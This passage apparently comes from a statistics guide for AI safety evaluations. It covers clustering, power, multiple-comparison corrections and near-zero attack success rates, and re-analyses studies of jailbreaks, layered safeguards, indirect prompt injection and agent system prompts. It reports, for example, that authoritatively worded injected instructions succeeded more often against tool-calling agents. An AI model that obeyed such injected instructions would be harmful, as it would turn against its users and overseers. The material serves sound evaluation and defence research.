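The attempts on one request form a cluster, a group of observations that resemble each other. If each of several clusters holds m attempts, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the success labels of two attempts on the same request. It is 0 if all requests are equally hard and 1 if every request always succeeds or always fails. With 100 requests, ten attempts each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Dividing the 1,000 attempts by 5.5 gives an effective sample size of about 182. Making a hundred attempts per request would raise it only to 198, and adding more attempts could never raise it above 200, the number of requests divided by ρ.

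The same arithmetic applies to any grouping. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error for an Anthropic model 3.05 times as large. That is a design effect of about 9, so the test gave roughly as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

Researchers often report a measure of clustering that resembles ρ but is a different quantity. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked an open-weight model behind seven safeguards. They tried each of 100 harmful behaviours three times against each safeguard, making 300 attempts per safeguard. In their statistical model, the choice of behaviour explained 69% of the variance in outcomes. That percentage applies to the logarithm of the odds of success (the logit scale), on which the model assumes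 a fixed amount of random variation, whereas the ρ in the formula applies to the zeros and ones that the judge records. Their fitted model implies a correlation of only about 0.49 between those labels for typical pairs of safeguards.

They also measured the correlation between runs directly, by attacking the model repeatedly with no safeguard, and found it was 0.62. At that correlation, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 134 independent ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed report an attack success rate of 74% for the undefended model, with a 95% interval from 69% to 79%, which is what 300 independent attempts would give. With an effective sample of 134, the interval would be about 67% to 81%.

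Clustering also affects the finer comparisons. One safeguard, which queries the model on several altered copies of a request and takes a vote, lowered the ASR to 65%. In a paired comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed found 43 attempts that succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 that succeeded only with it (p = 0.0003). Their test treats these 58 attempts as independent, although up to three can come from one behaviour. If the paired differences were as strongly correlated as the raw outcomes, the p-value would be about 0.014. They are probably less correlated, because comparing each behaviour with itself partly cancels out its difficulty, so the result would most likely remain significant in a corrected test.

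### More attempts or more requests

Miller gives a sample-size formula that covers pairing and repeated attempts together:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

In this version, n is the number of requests, δ is the difference to detect, and K_A and K_B are the attempts per request in the two conditions. The σ² terms measure how much single attempts vary on a given request. The ω² term measures how much the true difference between the conditions varies across requests. Extra attempts shrink only the σ² terms, so beyond some point adding more has almost no effect.

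This example uses 198 requests whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the conditions. The minimum detectable effect is 12.9 percentage points with one attempt per request, 6.8 with ten and 5.7 with unlimited attempts. Doubling the number of requests, with ten attempts each, lowers it to 4.8.

Miller's figures of 13.2 and 7.5 points for one and ten attempts come from setting ω² to 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. The same error affects the paper's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on a calculation that 969 questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference. The corrected number is 727.

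Extra attempts are useful only if responses vary. At temperature 0, a model's output is nearly deterministic, so repeated attempts mostly return the same answer and ρ is close to 1. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. In an example with evenly spread difficulty, lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions, which more attempts cannot reduce. It also changes the behaviour under study.

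### Many responses from few instructions

The cluster that limits a study can be something other than the request. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the instructions given to an automated attacker affect its success. They adapted each of five instruction templates from real red-teaming exercises to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 instructions. Running the resulting attacks on five models gave 20,812 usable responses.

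For a question about instructions, the effective sample size is closer to the 45 instructions than to the 20,812 responses. Each instruction accounts for about 460 responses, so even a tiny correlation (ρ) between responses to the same instruction greatly reduces the effective sample. It is about 3,700 if ρ is 0.01 and about 860 if ρ is 0.05. Feffer and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between templates, kinds of harm and target models, but not between individual instructions. Its p-values for instruction length and level of detail are therefore probably too small, although the effect of length is so strong that it could well remain significant in a model that allowed for those differences.

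The result for harm definitions is much weaker. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower ASR (15.1% compared with 18.7%, p = 0.042), but whether an instruction includes a definition depends entirely on which of only five templates it uses. There are at most ten ways to choose which templates include a definition, so a test that shuffled this label among them could not produce a p-value below 0.1. Feffer and colleagues warn that other features of the templates may explain the effect. They also found the same pattern with a more capable model as attacker and as target, but this added no templates.

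### Power by simulation

Researchers can estimate power by simulation when no simple formula applies, as with a design like that one, an attack that stops at its first success, or a judge that makes errors. They first write down their assumptions about how request difficulty varies, what the baseline ASR is, how large the effect is and how often the judge is wrong. A program then generates an artificial data set with the planned numbers of requests, attempts and models, and runs the planned analysis on it, including any exclusions. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of data sets with a significant result is the estimated power. With 2,000 repetitions and a power near 80%, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.9 percentage points.

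The simulated data must include every source of variation that the conclusion is meant to cover. For example, a simulation of the instruction study would draw five new templates in each run, because the study's conclusion is about instructions in general. Simulation can also estimate power for interaction terms, which need far more data than simple comparisons.

Researchers should also run the simulation with the effect set to zero. The share of significant results is then the false positive rate, and a rate well above 5% means the analysis is wrong. Suppose two conditions use different sets of 100 requests with ten attempts each, ρ is 0.5, and the analysis treats all the attempts as independent. With no true difference, about 40% of the simulated studies would find a significant difference.

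Simulation, or exact calculation where feasible, is also safer when successes are few. The 48% for model B comes from adding up exact probabilities for the test the researchers used, whereas the normal approximation behind the sample-size formulas gives 58%.

The simulated power depends on the assumed inputs, and a researcher who wants a reassuring answer can usually find inputs that give one. It is better to run the simulation over a range of plausible values and report the worst cases along with the expected one. Pilot data help, but an estimate of ρ from ten requests is very uncertain.

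### Power calculated from the observed effect

Researchers sometimes calculate power after a study, using the effect they observed as if it were the true one. This is called observed power, and it adds nothing to the p-value. For a simple two-sided test at the 5% level, each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
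| 0.50 | 10% |

A non-significant result always has an observed power below about 50%, so citing low observed power to explain the result only repeats that it was not significant. The calculation also treats the estimated effect as the true effect, and that estimate is noisiest in small studies, where researchers are most tempted to calculate observed power.

One experiment in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) compared four wordings of an injected instruction, each in the same 20 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 12 scenarios (60%) with an authoritative wording and in 5 (25%) with a neutral one. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the p-value from the exact probabilities of such counts, gave p = 0.054. Rashidi reports that the study had "approximately 67% power" to detect this gap and that 28 scenarios per wording would have been enough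 for 80%.

The 67% comes from the normal approximation. The standard error of the difference is √((0.24 + 0.1875)/20), or 14.6 points, and a true difference of 35 points would exceed 1.96 standard errors in about 67% of samples. But the study used Fisher's test, which is more conservative in small samples. Its p-value was just above 0.05, while the test based on the normal approximation would have given 0.017 for the same counts. Adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes that are significant under Fisher's test gives a power of 49%, close to the 50% expected when the p-value is just above 0.05. For 80% power with Fisher's test, the study would have needed about 36 scenarios per wording, rather than the 28 that the normal approximation gives.

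The study's power against the real difference is unknown because the real difference is unknown, so neither 67% nor 49% can be taken as that power. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 to 64 points, and over that range the power goes from under 10% to nearly 100%. The size of effect the design could have detected is more useful. Starting from an ASR of 60%, Fisher's test with 20 scenarios per group reaches 80% power only if the ASR falls by 45 points, to 15%. This calculation uses the observed baseline but not the observed effect, so it does not just restate the p-value.

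Rashidi could also have used a better test, comparing the wordings scenario by scenario as in the model A example, since every wording used the same 20 scenarios. If the neutral wording never succeeded where the authoritative one failed, the scenarios in which only one wording succeeded would split 7 to 0 in favor of the authoritative wording (p = 0.016). With one scenario in which only the neutral wording succeeded, the split would be 8 to 1 (p = 0.039), and with two it would be 9 to 2 (p = 0.065). The difference may therefore be significant in the data Rashidi already has. Anyone who chose the paired test only after seeing the p-value of 0.054 would have to call the result exploratory.

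### A claim of over 90% power at 200 cases

A claim about the power of a benchmark needs the same details as a claim about a single comparison. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one whose attack had 392 responses per request) offer 200 harmful questions for comparing jailbreak methods. They resampled their results and found that with 200 questions, the 95% intervals for the ASR were on average 6.21 points wide. Since the differences between methods "typically exceed 10%", they conclude that the benchmark has over 90% power in pairwise comparisons. They do not say which test the power figure refers to or show the calculation.

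The claim is right for an average pair of methods. An interval 6.21 points wide implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for each method, or 2.2 for the difference between two separate samples. A true difference of 10 points would then be significant more than 99% of the time. Comparing the methods question by question would probably increase power further.

Interval widths vary a lot around this average, however, and are narrower for methods with an ASR near zero than for those with a moderate ASR. If two methods both have intervals twice as wide as the average, the power to detect a 10-point difference is about 61%, the same as for a true difference of 5 points between two methods with average intervals. "Typical" differences exceed 10 points, but that does not raise the power for closer comparisons, where readers most need to know whether a ranking is reliable.

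The result also depends on the unusual scoring. Huang and colleagues score each response by the fraction of a checklist it satisfies, and such fractions usually vary less than yes-or-no labels. With a yes-or-no judge and the same 200 questions, a comparison of separate samples would have only 64% power to distinguish a true ASR of 30% from one of 20%. The claim of 90% power therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other judges or for 200-question benchmarks in general.

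### Non-significant results and equivalence tests

A non-significant result is not evidence of no effect, as model B's results showed. Rashidi treats one as evidence of no effect in another experiment, which varied how many turns the agent could take. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 scenarios with a limit of five turns and in 13 of 20 with a limit of seven. The p-value was 1.000, and Rashidi concludes that the limit "is not a risk factor in this setting". If the scenarios were independent samples, as the test assumes, the interval for the change would run from a decrease of 25 percentage points to an increase of 35. The agents' logs are better evidence for the conclusion, because they show that most runs ended well before the limit.

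Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They first fix a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true effect is at or below the negative margin and one of the hypothesis that it is at or above the positive margin. If they reject both at the 5% level, they declare the effect equivalent to zero within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to leaving 5% in one tail.

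In the scaffolding study, Gringras registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points. The 0.8-point drop with ReAct has a 90% interval from −1.19 to −0.30, which lies inside the margin, so the effect counts as equivalent to zero. The drop is also statistically significant, since its 95% interval (−1.2 to −0.2) excludes zero. Together, these results suggest that ReAct probably lowers measured safety, but by less than 2 points. The effect of the multi-agent scaffold was also both equivalent to zero and statistically significant, with a 90% interval from −1.37 to −0.28.

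Other results in the study showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). This change did not pass the equivalence test, and the average masked a fall of 16.8 points for one model and a rise of 18.8 for another. In the format experiment, scores on factual questions were 1.0 point lower in open-ended form. Gringras notes that this difference is not significant and that the study does not establish equivalence either. The comparison used ten questions, too few to have much chance of establishing equivalence.

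An equivalence test needs power too, and often more data than an ordinary test. With 500 separate cases per group and 90% safe answers, the 90% interval extends 3.1 points on either side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside a 2-point margin even if the observed difference were zero. Gringras could demonstrate equivalence for the overall effects because the analysis pooled about 15,000 answers per configuration and used the same questions for each. Only four of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks passed the equivalence test.

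Statistical analysis cannot determine whether 2 points is the right margin. The effect of ReAct amounts to one more unsafe answer in every 133 queries, or about 7,500 in a million. That increase may be unimportant for trivia benchmark errors but unacceptable for instructions that help someone hurt people. A 2-point margin would also be far too wide for an ASR of 1%, because a tripling of the rate would count as no change. Equivalence on average does not imply equivalence for each model. With ReAct, the estimated changes ranged from −2.8 points for Mistral Large 2 to +2.4 for Llama 4, both outside the margin.

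### Whether confidence intervals make power unnecessary

A common objection is that power matters only before a study, because once the data are in, a confidence interval shows which effects they are compatible with, while power describes only what might have happened. This is correct as an objection to observed power. For model B, the interval from −2 to 8 points is more informative about the defence than any power figure could be.

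A reader can approximate the minimum detectable effect from the 95% interval. At 80% power, that effect is 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.4 times the interval's half-width. For the overall effect of ReAct, the half-width is 0.5 points, so the design could detect an effect of about 0.7 points. This shortcut fails when the standard error changes with the size of the effect. For model B, it gives 7.4 points, but the study had only 48% power to detect a fall of 7.5 points. A more effective defence would have changed the outcome on more requests, which would have increased the standard error.

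The planned power calculation is still worth reporting briefly in the finished report, because it records which effect the researchers thought worth detecting before they saw the results. Without that record, they can decide afterwards that any effect they failed to detect was too small to matter.

Reporting a design's power also helps readers see that significant results from small studies may exaggerate the true effect. In the comparison of wordings, five successes out of 20 in one group meant that the other group needed at least 13 for significance, a gap of 40 points. If the true gap were 20 points, a study with those five successes could reach significance only by overstating it at least twofold. The interval around such an estimate would look normal, so readers could anticipate the exaggeration only from the size of the study.

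## Correcting for multiple comparisons

A 0.05 threshold limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a single test, but studies of attacks rarely include only one test. Suppose a team tests 20 defences, each on its own sample of requests, and none has any effect. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no significant effect, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance that at least one useless defence shows a significant effect is therefore 64%.

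A family is a set of tests for which researchers control a joint error rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, which is 64% for the 20 defences. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. A team that will recommend a single defence for deployment needs a low family-wise error rate, since its one recommendation could be the false positive. The false discovery rate is better suited to a team that screens 500 attacks to choose 50 for closer study, because that team can tolerate two or three false positives among the 50.

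### Three procedures on one list

Suppose a team compares eight new attacks with a standard one and gets these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

| Attack | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | all three procedures |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | all three procedures |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
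| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.036 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 7 | 0.046 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | none |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | none |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, here 0.00625. Attacks 1 and 2 remain significant. The correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive to 0.05 or less, because that chance is never more than the sum of the chances for the eight separate tests, and eight times 0.00625 is 0.05. This is true however strongly the tests are correlated.

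Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with the same limit, 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Attack 3 is now significant, but attack 4 and those after it are not. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%. If k of the eight attacks perform the same as the standard one, at least k tests remain when the procedure reaches the first of them, so the limit there is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of k such p-values falls below 0.05/k is at most 5%. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer significant results, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni's is that it also gives simple confidence intervals.

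The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The limit for each p-value is 0.05 times its rank, divided by eight. The largest p-value within its limit is significant, and so are all smaller ones. Here the largest is attack 6's, so attack 5 is also significant, although its p-value of 0.034 is above its own limit. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. It applies only to the list of significant results as a whole, so the chance that attack 6 is a false positive may be well above 5%.

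Without correction, seven of the eight attacks would be significant. Researchers often report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by eight. The Holm correction multiplies each one by the number of tests that remain, so attack 4 gets 5 × 0.012 = 0.060. If a Holm-adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

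Adding tests to the family affects the three procedures differently. Suppose the team adds twelve attacks that far outperform the standard one, with p-values near zero. The Bonferroni limit falls to 0.0025, and attack 2 is no longer significant. Under Holm's procedure, nothing changes for the original eight, because the twelve new attacks pass first and leave the same eight tests. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, attack 7 moves to rank 19 of 20, where the limit is 0.0475, so its unchanged p-value of 0.046 becomes significant. A team using Benjamini-Hochberg can therefore make a weak result significant by adding tests with obvious results, even unintentionally.

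Comparisons within one evaluation usually overlap, so the 64% figure is too high. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of the simulated studies, compared with the 26.5% that independent tests would give. The Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 4.2%.

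Bonferroni's method can be much too strict when there are many comparisons and the tests are strongly correlated. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives the example of a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts. That makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold for each p-value is 0.00006. Arawjo recommends two less strict procedures, Shaffer's and, with at least 30 items, Romano and Wolf's. Shaffer's uses the fact that some combinations of hypotheses are impossible, since if A equals B and B equals C, then A cannot differ from C. Romano and Wolf's resamples the data to estimate how strongly the tests are correlated. The developer could also compare only the current combination with each of the others, which reduces the number of tests from 780 to 39.

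### What belongs in the family

All these procedures depend on which tests are counted, and no formula can determine that. In the invented evaluation, the p-value for model A's defence was 0.0043 before rounding. It remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for a family of up to 11 tests, but not for a family of 12. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, a critique in a medical journal, calls this the method's main weakness: "the interpretation of a finding depends on the number of other tests performed".

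Defining the family as a table is clearly bad, because researchers can halve the correction by splitting the table in two. Defining it as the whole paper is also clearly bad. A team that publishes 20 comparisons together then faces a stricter significance threshold than one that spreads them over four papers, and every extra check the team reports makes its main result harder to establish. A separate family for each model is reasonable when there is a separate question about each one, for instance when six developers each want to know about their own product, but not if the abstract then reports whichever model showed the largest effect.

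The family of tests is easiest to defend when it includes every test that could have supported the same claim. If a result from any one of 12 attacks would have let researchers write "we present a stronger attack" in the abstract, the family is all 12 tests, including any that the paper leaves out.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) handles most of this well. It tested whether the wording of a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, affects how often AI agents attempt forbidden actions with their tools. Cartagena and Teixeira ran six models under three wordings: a neutral one, one with a safety reminder and one that encouraged tool use. They planned to compare each pair of wordings for each model, which gave 18 comparisons and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/18, or 0.0028. All 18 differences were significant at 0.05, and 16 remained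 significant after the correction. They left their unplanned analyses, such as those by domain and scenario, uncorrected and labelled them exploratory. Readers can correct these themselves. In one, naming the tools in the request made a significant difference for only one of the six models (p = 0.018), and multiplying by six gives 0.11, which is not significant at 0.05.

The two planned comparisons that were not significant after correction were between the neutral and tool-encouraging wordings, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017). Holm's procedure would have found both significant, because its thresholds for the two largest of 18 p-values are 0.025 and 0.05. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore lost two findings by using a correction that gives no more protection against false positives than Holm's.

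However, any correction depends on the original p-values, and these are probably too small because the test treats three runs of the same scenario as independent. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this. When they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 results remained significant across 100 random selections, including all six comparisons between the neutral wording and the safety reminder. They give the sample size for this check as about 84 interactions per model and wording, but keeping one run in three from the 756 in their main table leaves 252. The larger figure also fits the published rates, which give 13 p-values below 0.0028 with 252 interactions but only about ten with 84. Even the 252 interactions come from 42 scenarios, so some of the dependence remains. On the other hand, every wording used the same scenarios, so a paired test would have recovered some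 precision.

### Claims that need every test to pass

"At least one of our attacks beats the standard one" is a union claim. Any one of several significant results would support it, so each extra test adds a chance of error, and researchers need to correct for this. "Our model is better on both measures" is a conjunction claim, which needs no correction. If it is false, the model is no better on at least one measure, and researchers will make the claim only if the test of that measure gives a false positive. With a threshold of 0.05 for each test, this happens at most 5% of the time. However, requiring every test to be significant reduces power. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both be significant 64% of the time, and ten will all be significant only 11% of the time.

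OpenAI's researchers made a conjunction claim about their reasoning model o1. Guan and colleagues (2024) reported a "Pareto improvement" over existing models, which meant that o1 refused more harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the public benchmark results alone support this in a comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated the counts by measuring a published chart:

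| Benchmark | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests handled safely) | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 8.6 points | 3.0 points | 2.9 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (no wrongful refusal) | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 4.0 points | 2.6 points | 1.5 | 0.12 |

The standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate for the two models combined (83.2% on one benchmark and 90.8% on the other), and z is the difference divided by the standard error. The conjunction claim, that o1 is better on both benchmarks, depends on the larger p-value, which is too large to establish it. The data support the union claim, that o1 is better on at least one benchmark, because doubling the smaller p-value (0.004) to correct for two tests gives 0.008.

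Both models answered the same prompts, but the chart does not show which prompts each got wrong, so Beyer and colleagues could not run a paired test. Such a test might have changed the XSTest result, because the paired p-value would be below 0.05 if Claude succeeded where o1 failed on five prompts or fewer. The StrongREJECT result is also uncertain because it relies on an automated judge. With human labels, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

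This does not show that the original claim was wrong. Beyer and colleagues say the findings of the work as a whole "remain sound and well-supported", because Guan and colleagues also tested o1 on larger internal datasets. But they argue that outsiders could not have reached the same conclusion from the public benchmarks, which most academic comparisons depend on.

### Rankings of many models

A leaderboard compares every pair of models it ranks. *evalci* includes a re-analysis of nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs. After Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps were 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

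The published accuracies imply unadjusted p-values of roughly 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for these gaps, so each would be significant if it were the only comparison. All three would also be significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because they are the largest of the 36 p-values and their thresholds are therefore close to 0.05. The number of gaps that count as real is therefore five or eight, depending on which error rate the reader wants to control. Holm's procedure would give nearly the same answer for a family of only the eight neighbouring pairs as for all 36, because the large gaps pass first and leave the same three tests at the end. The re-analysis was limited to total scores, so it could not pair the models' answers question by question. A paired test would probably find fewer ties.

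Mandujano Reyes had six small open models' individual answers to 1,497 questions from a harder version of the same test, so the models' answers could be paired by question. Scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test of whether the models differ at all. Here that test gave p = 0.0005, but it does not show which models differ. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly without correction, and three did after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction.

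A mixed model with terms for questions and subjects confirmed the difference in two of those three pairs. The third pair had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033, which Mandujano Reyes presents as a sign of how fragile a borderline claim can be. Holm's procedure would have counted that difference as significant, since its limit for the third-smallest of 15 p-values is 0.0038. When a ranking depends on such details, it is better to report the models as a group that the data cannot separate.

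### Objections to correcting at all

In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that researchers should never correct. The risk of rejecting any particular true null hypothesis is 5%, whether a researcher examines one hypothesis or a billion, and correction lowers that risk only by making real effects easier to miss. He also argued that researchers who correct assume a "universal null hypothesis", on which chance is the first explanation for everything observed, whereas scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. He thought researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, and should not penalise themselves for looking at many things.

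The loss of power he describes is large. If a team makes 20 comparisons, each with 80% power at the 0.05 level, a Bonferroni correction cuts the power of each to 41%, and the team would need about 1.9 times as many requests to restore it to 80%. The argument about the universal null is weaker. Frane replies that Bonferroni's method controls the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so a researcher who uses it need not believe that chance explains every result.

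Rothman's policy works best when a study reports every comparison and treats the significant ones as leads. A reader who sees all 20 results can expect about one false positive if none of the attacks has a real effect. The policy fails when a paper highlights the best of 20 attacks because it had the lowest p-value, since choosing an attack this way raises the risk of a false positive above the 5% that applies to one chosen at random.

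Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) raise a different objection in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. They accept that multiple comparisons cause errors but reject the usual remedy, and propose estimating all the effects together in a multilevel model. The model pulls each estimate towards the group average, which they call partial pooling, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy or the true effects seem to vary little. Classical corrections instead leave each estimate unchanged and widen its interval.

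Suppose a defence lowers the ASR by an average of 6 points across eight categories of request. Its true effects vary between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the estimate for each category has a standard error of 5 points. The largest observed reduction is 18 points, in the fraud category, with a 95% interval from 8 to 28. A Bonferroni correction for eight categories keeps the estimate at 18 and widens the interval to between 4 and 32. If the average and the spread of the true effects are known, partial pooling moves the estimate halfway to the average, to 12 points, because half of the variation in the observed effects is sampling error. The new interval, from about 5 to 19, is narrower than the original, and the new estimate corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking out the largest effect.

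Partial pooling is probably the better approach for comparing many similar categories or attacks, but the effects must be similar enough to treat as draws from one population. With only eight categories, the estimate of how much the effects vary is also uncertain. Partial pooling pulls real exceptions toward the average too, so if the defence fails completely in one category, the model will still estimate a small benefit there.

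The benefit also depends on pooling the effects that the researchers compare. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret research claims, made no correction and cited Gelman and colleagues' argument. Its statistical models had random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. These shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but they do not shrink a difference between laypeople and scientists unless the model pools that difference too. Mandujano Reyes's mixed model also pooled questions and subjects but not the language models, and the analysis corrected the comparisons between language models. In an online discussion of his and his colleagues' paper, Gelman (2008) wrote that without partial pooling, "you do have to worry about these things".

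### When the finding is a harm

A further objection in safety work is that correction reduces false positives but makes real harms easier to miss, which may be much worse. Suppose an update makes a model less safe in one of ten categories, and the test for that category has 50% power. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests lowers the power to 20%. A developer who wants to find no harm could lower the power further by adding categories, and the procedure would still look rigorous.

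Some medical researchers leave safety outcomes uncorrected for this reason. *Drug-target Mendelian randomization analysis supports lowering plasma ANGPTL3, ANGPTL4, and APOC3 levels* used genetic data to predict the effects of drugs for heart disease. The researchers corrected the main analyses for 40 comparisons but did not correct the analysis of swollen lymph nodes, a possible side effect, because they thought identifying safety concerns was more important.

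*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of the objection on real data. The study gave four models a description of the user's state, such as how focused or overloaded the person was, to see whether their responses improved. Human raters also checked for serious safety failures. One concern was that a model told its user had little capacity might soften urgent medical advice. With the description and a set of instructions for adapting to it, 6 of 72 cases failed, compared with 1 of 72 without either. The difference was 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 15.7), with p = 0.116 before Holm's correction across the safety comparisons and p = 0.579 after it. The paper does not list the comparisons, but the ratio of the two p-values suggests that there were five.

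The uncorrected p-value of 0.116 was already above 0.05, so the correction did not hide a significant result. But the adjusted p-value makes the imbalance look negligible, when the design left little chance of a significant result. With one failure in the baseline group, the other group would have needed eight failures to reach p < 0.05, and ten to remain significant after a correction for five tests. Even if all seven failures had occurred with the description and instructions, the p-value would have been 0.013, or 0.067 after multiplying by five. The small sample accounts for most of the lack of power, and the correction reduced power somewhat further.

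Arroyo Gallego and colleagues report the counts and the interval, call the finding "hypothesis-generating", and do not claim that the instructions harm or improve safety. Citing only "adjusted p = 0.579" as evidence of safety would ignore the interval, which includes an increase in failures of more than 15 points.

The objection is therefore strongest when people treat "no significant harm" as a finding of safety. A claim that something is harmful and a claim that it is safe start from opposite null hypotheses. Researchers who claim harm have to reject the hypothesis of no difference, so a false positive is a false alarm. Researchers who claim safety need one side of an equivalence test, which rejects a harm as large as the margin, so a false positive is a false assurance. Whether they need to correct then depends on how the claim combines its tests:

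| Claim | Error to fear | Correct across the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| The update made the model less safe in at least one of ten categories | False alarm | Yes, to confirm the harm; not to flag it for follow-up |
| The update made the model less safe in all ten categories | False alarm | No, each test must pass |
| The update did not raise the ASR by the margin or more in any of the ten categories | False assurance | No, each test must pass |
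| At least one of eight defences keeps the ASR below the limit | False assurance | Yes |

The third claim is the one developers usually make when they release a model. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a small or noisy study will fail to show safety in some category, and adding categories makes the claim harder to support. PresenceBench could not support it with a margin of 5 points, because the interval extends to 15.7. The last claim is easy to overlook. A developer who tries eight defences and deploys whichever one passes has eight chances of a false assurance.

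False alarms also matter, because people stop paying attention to the results if every update triggers an investigation in one category or another. A team can limit this by using the uncorrected tests, or the false discovery rate, to decide which harms to investigate, and then testing only those on new cases. A follow-up test of this PresenceBench comparison alone would need no correction. If the true failure rates match the observed 8.3% and 1.4%, the sample-size formula gives about 147 cases per group for 80% power. Fisher's test would need somewhat more, and so would detecting a smaller difference.

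## What a zero or near-zero attack success rate shows

Suppose an attack fails on all 100 requests in an evaluation, with one attempt at each. The observed ASR is 0%, and its standard error is also 0, because √(0 × 1/100) = 0. The usual 95% interval therefore runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 100 failures are enough to rule out any chance of success. With two successes, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though an ASR can't be negative.

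Both problems arise because the formula estimates uncertainty from the observed rate. A sample with no successes has no variation, so the estimated uncertainty is zero however small the sample is.

### Three intervals that work near zero

The 95% exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains every true rate that the data do not rule out. Its upper end is the rate at which a result this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a result this high or higher would be equally unlikely. After zero successes in n attempts, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

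The Wilson interval also tests each candidate rate against the data. It uses the normal approximation, but takes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one, so the interval does not collapse. With observed rate p and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each true rate is before the data are seen. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, k successes in n attempts give a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the true rate. The interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

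| Method | 0 successes in 100 | 2 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (p ± 1.96 standard errors) | 0% to 0% | −0.74% to 4.74% |
| Exact | 0% to 3.62% | 0.24% to 7.04% |
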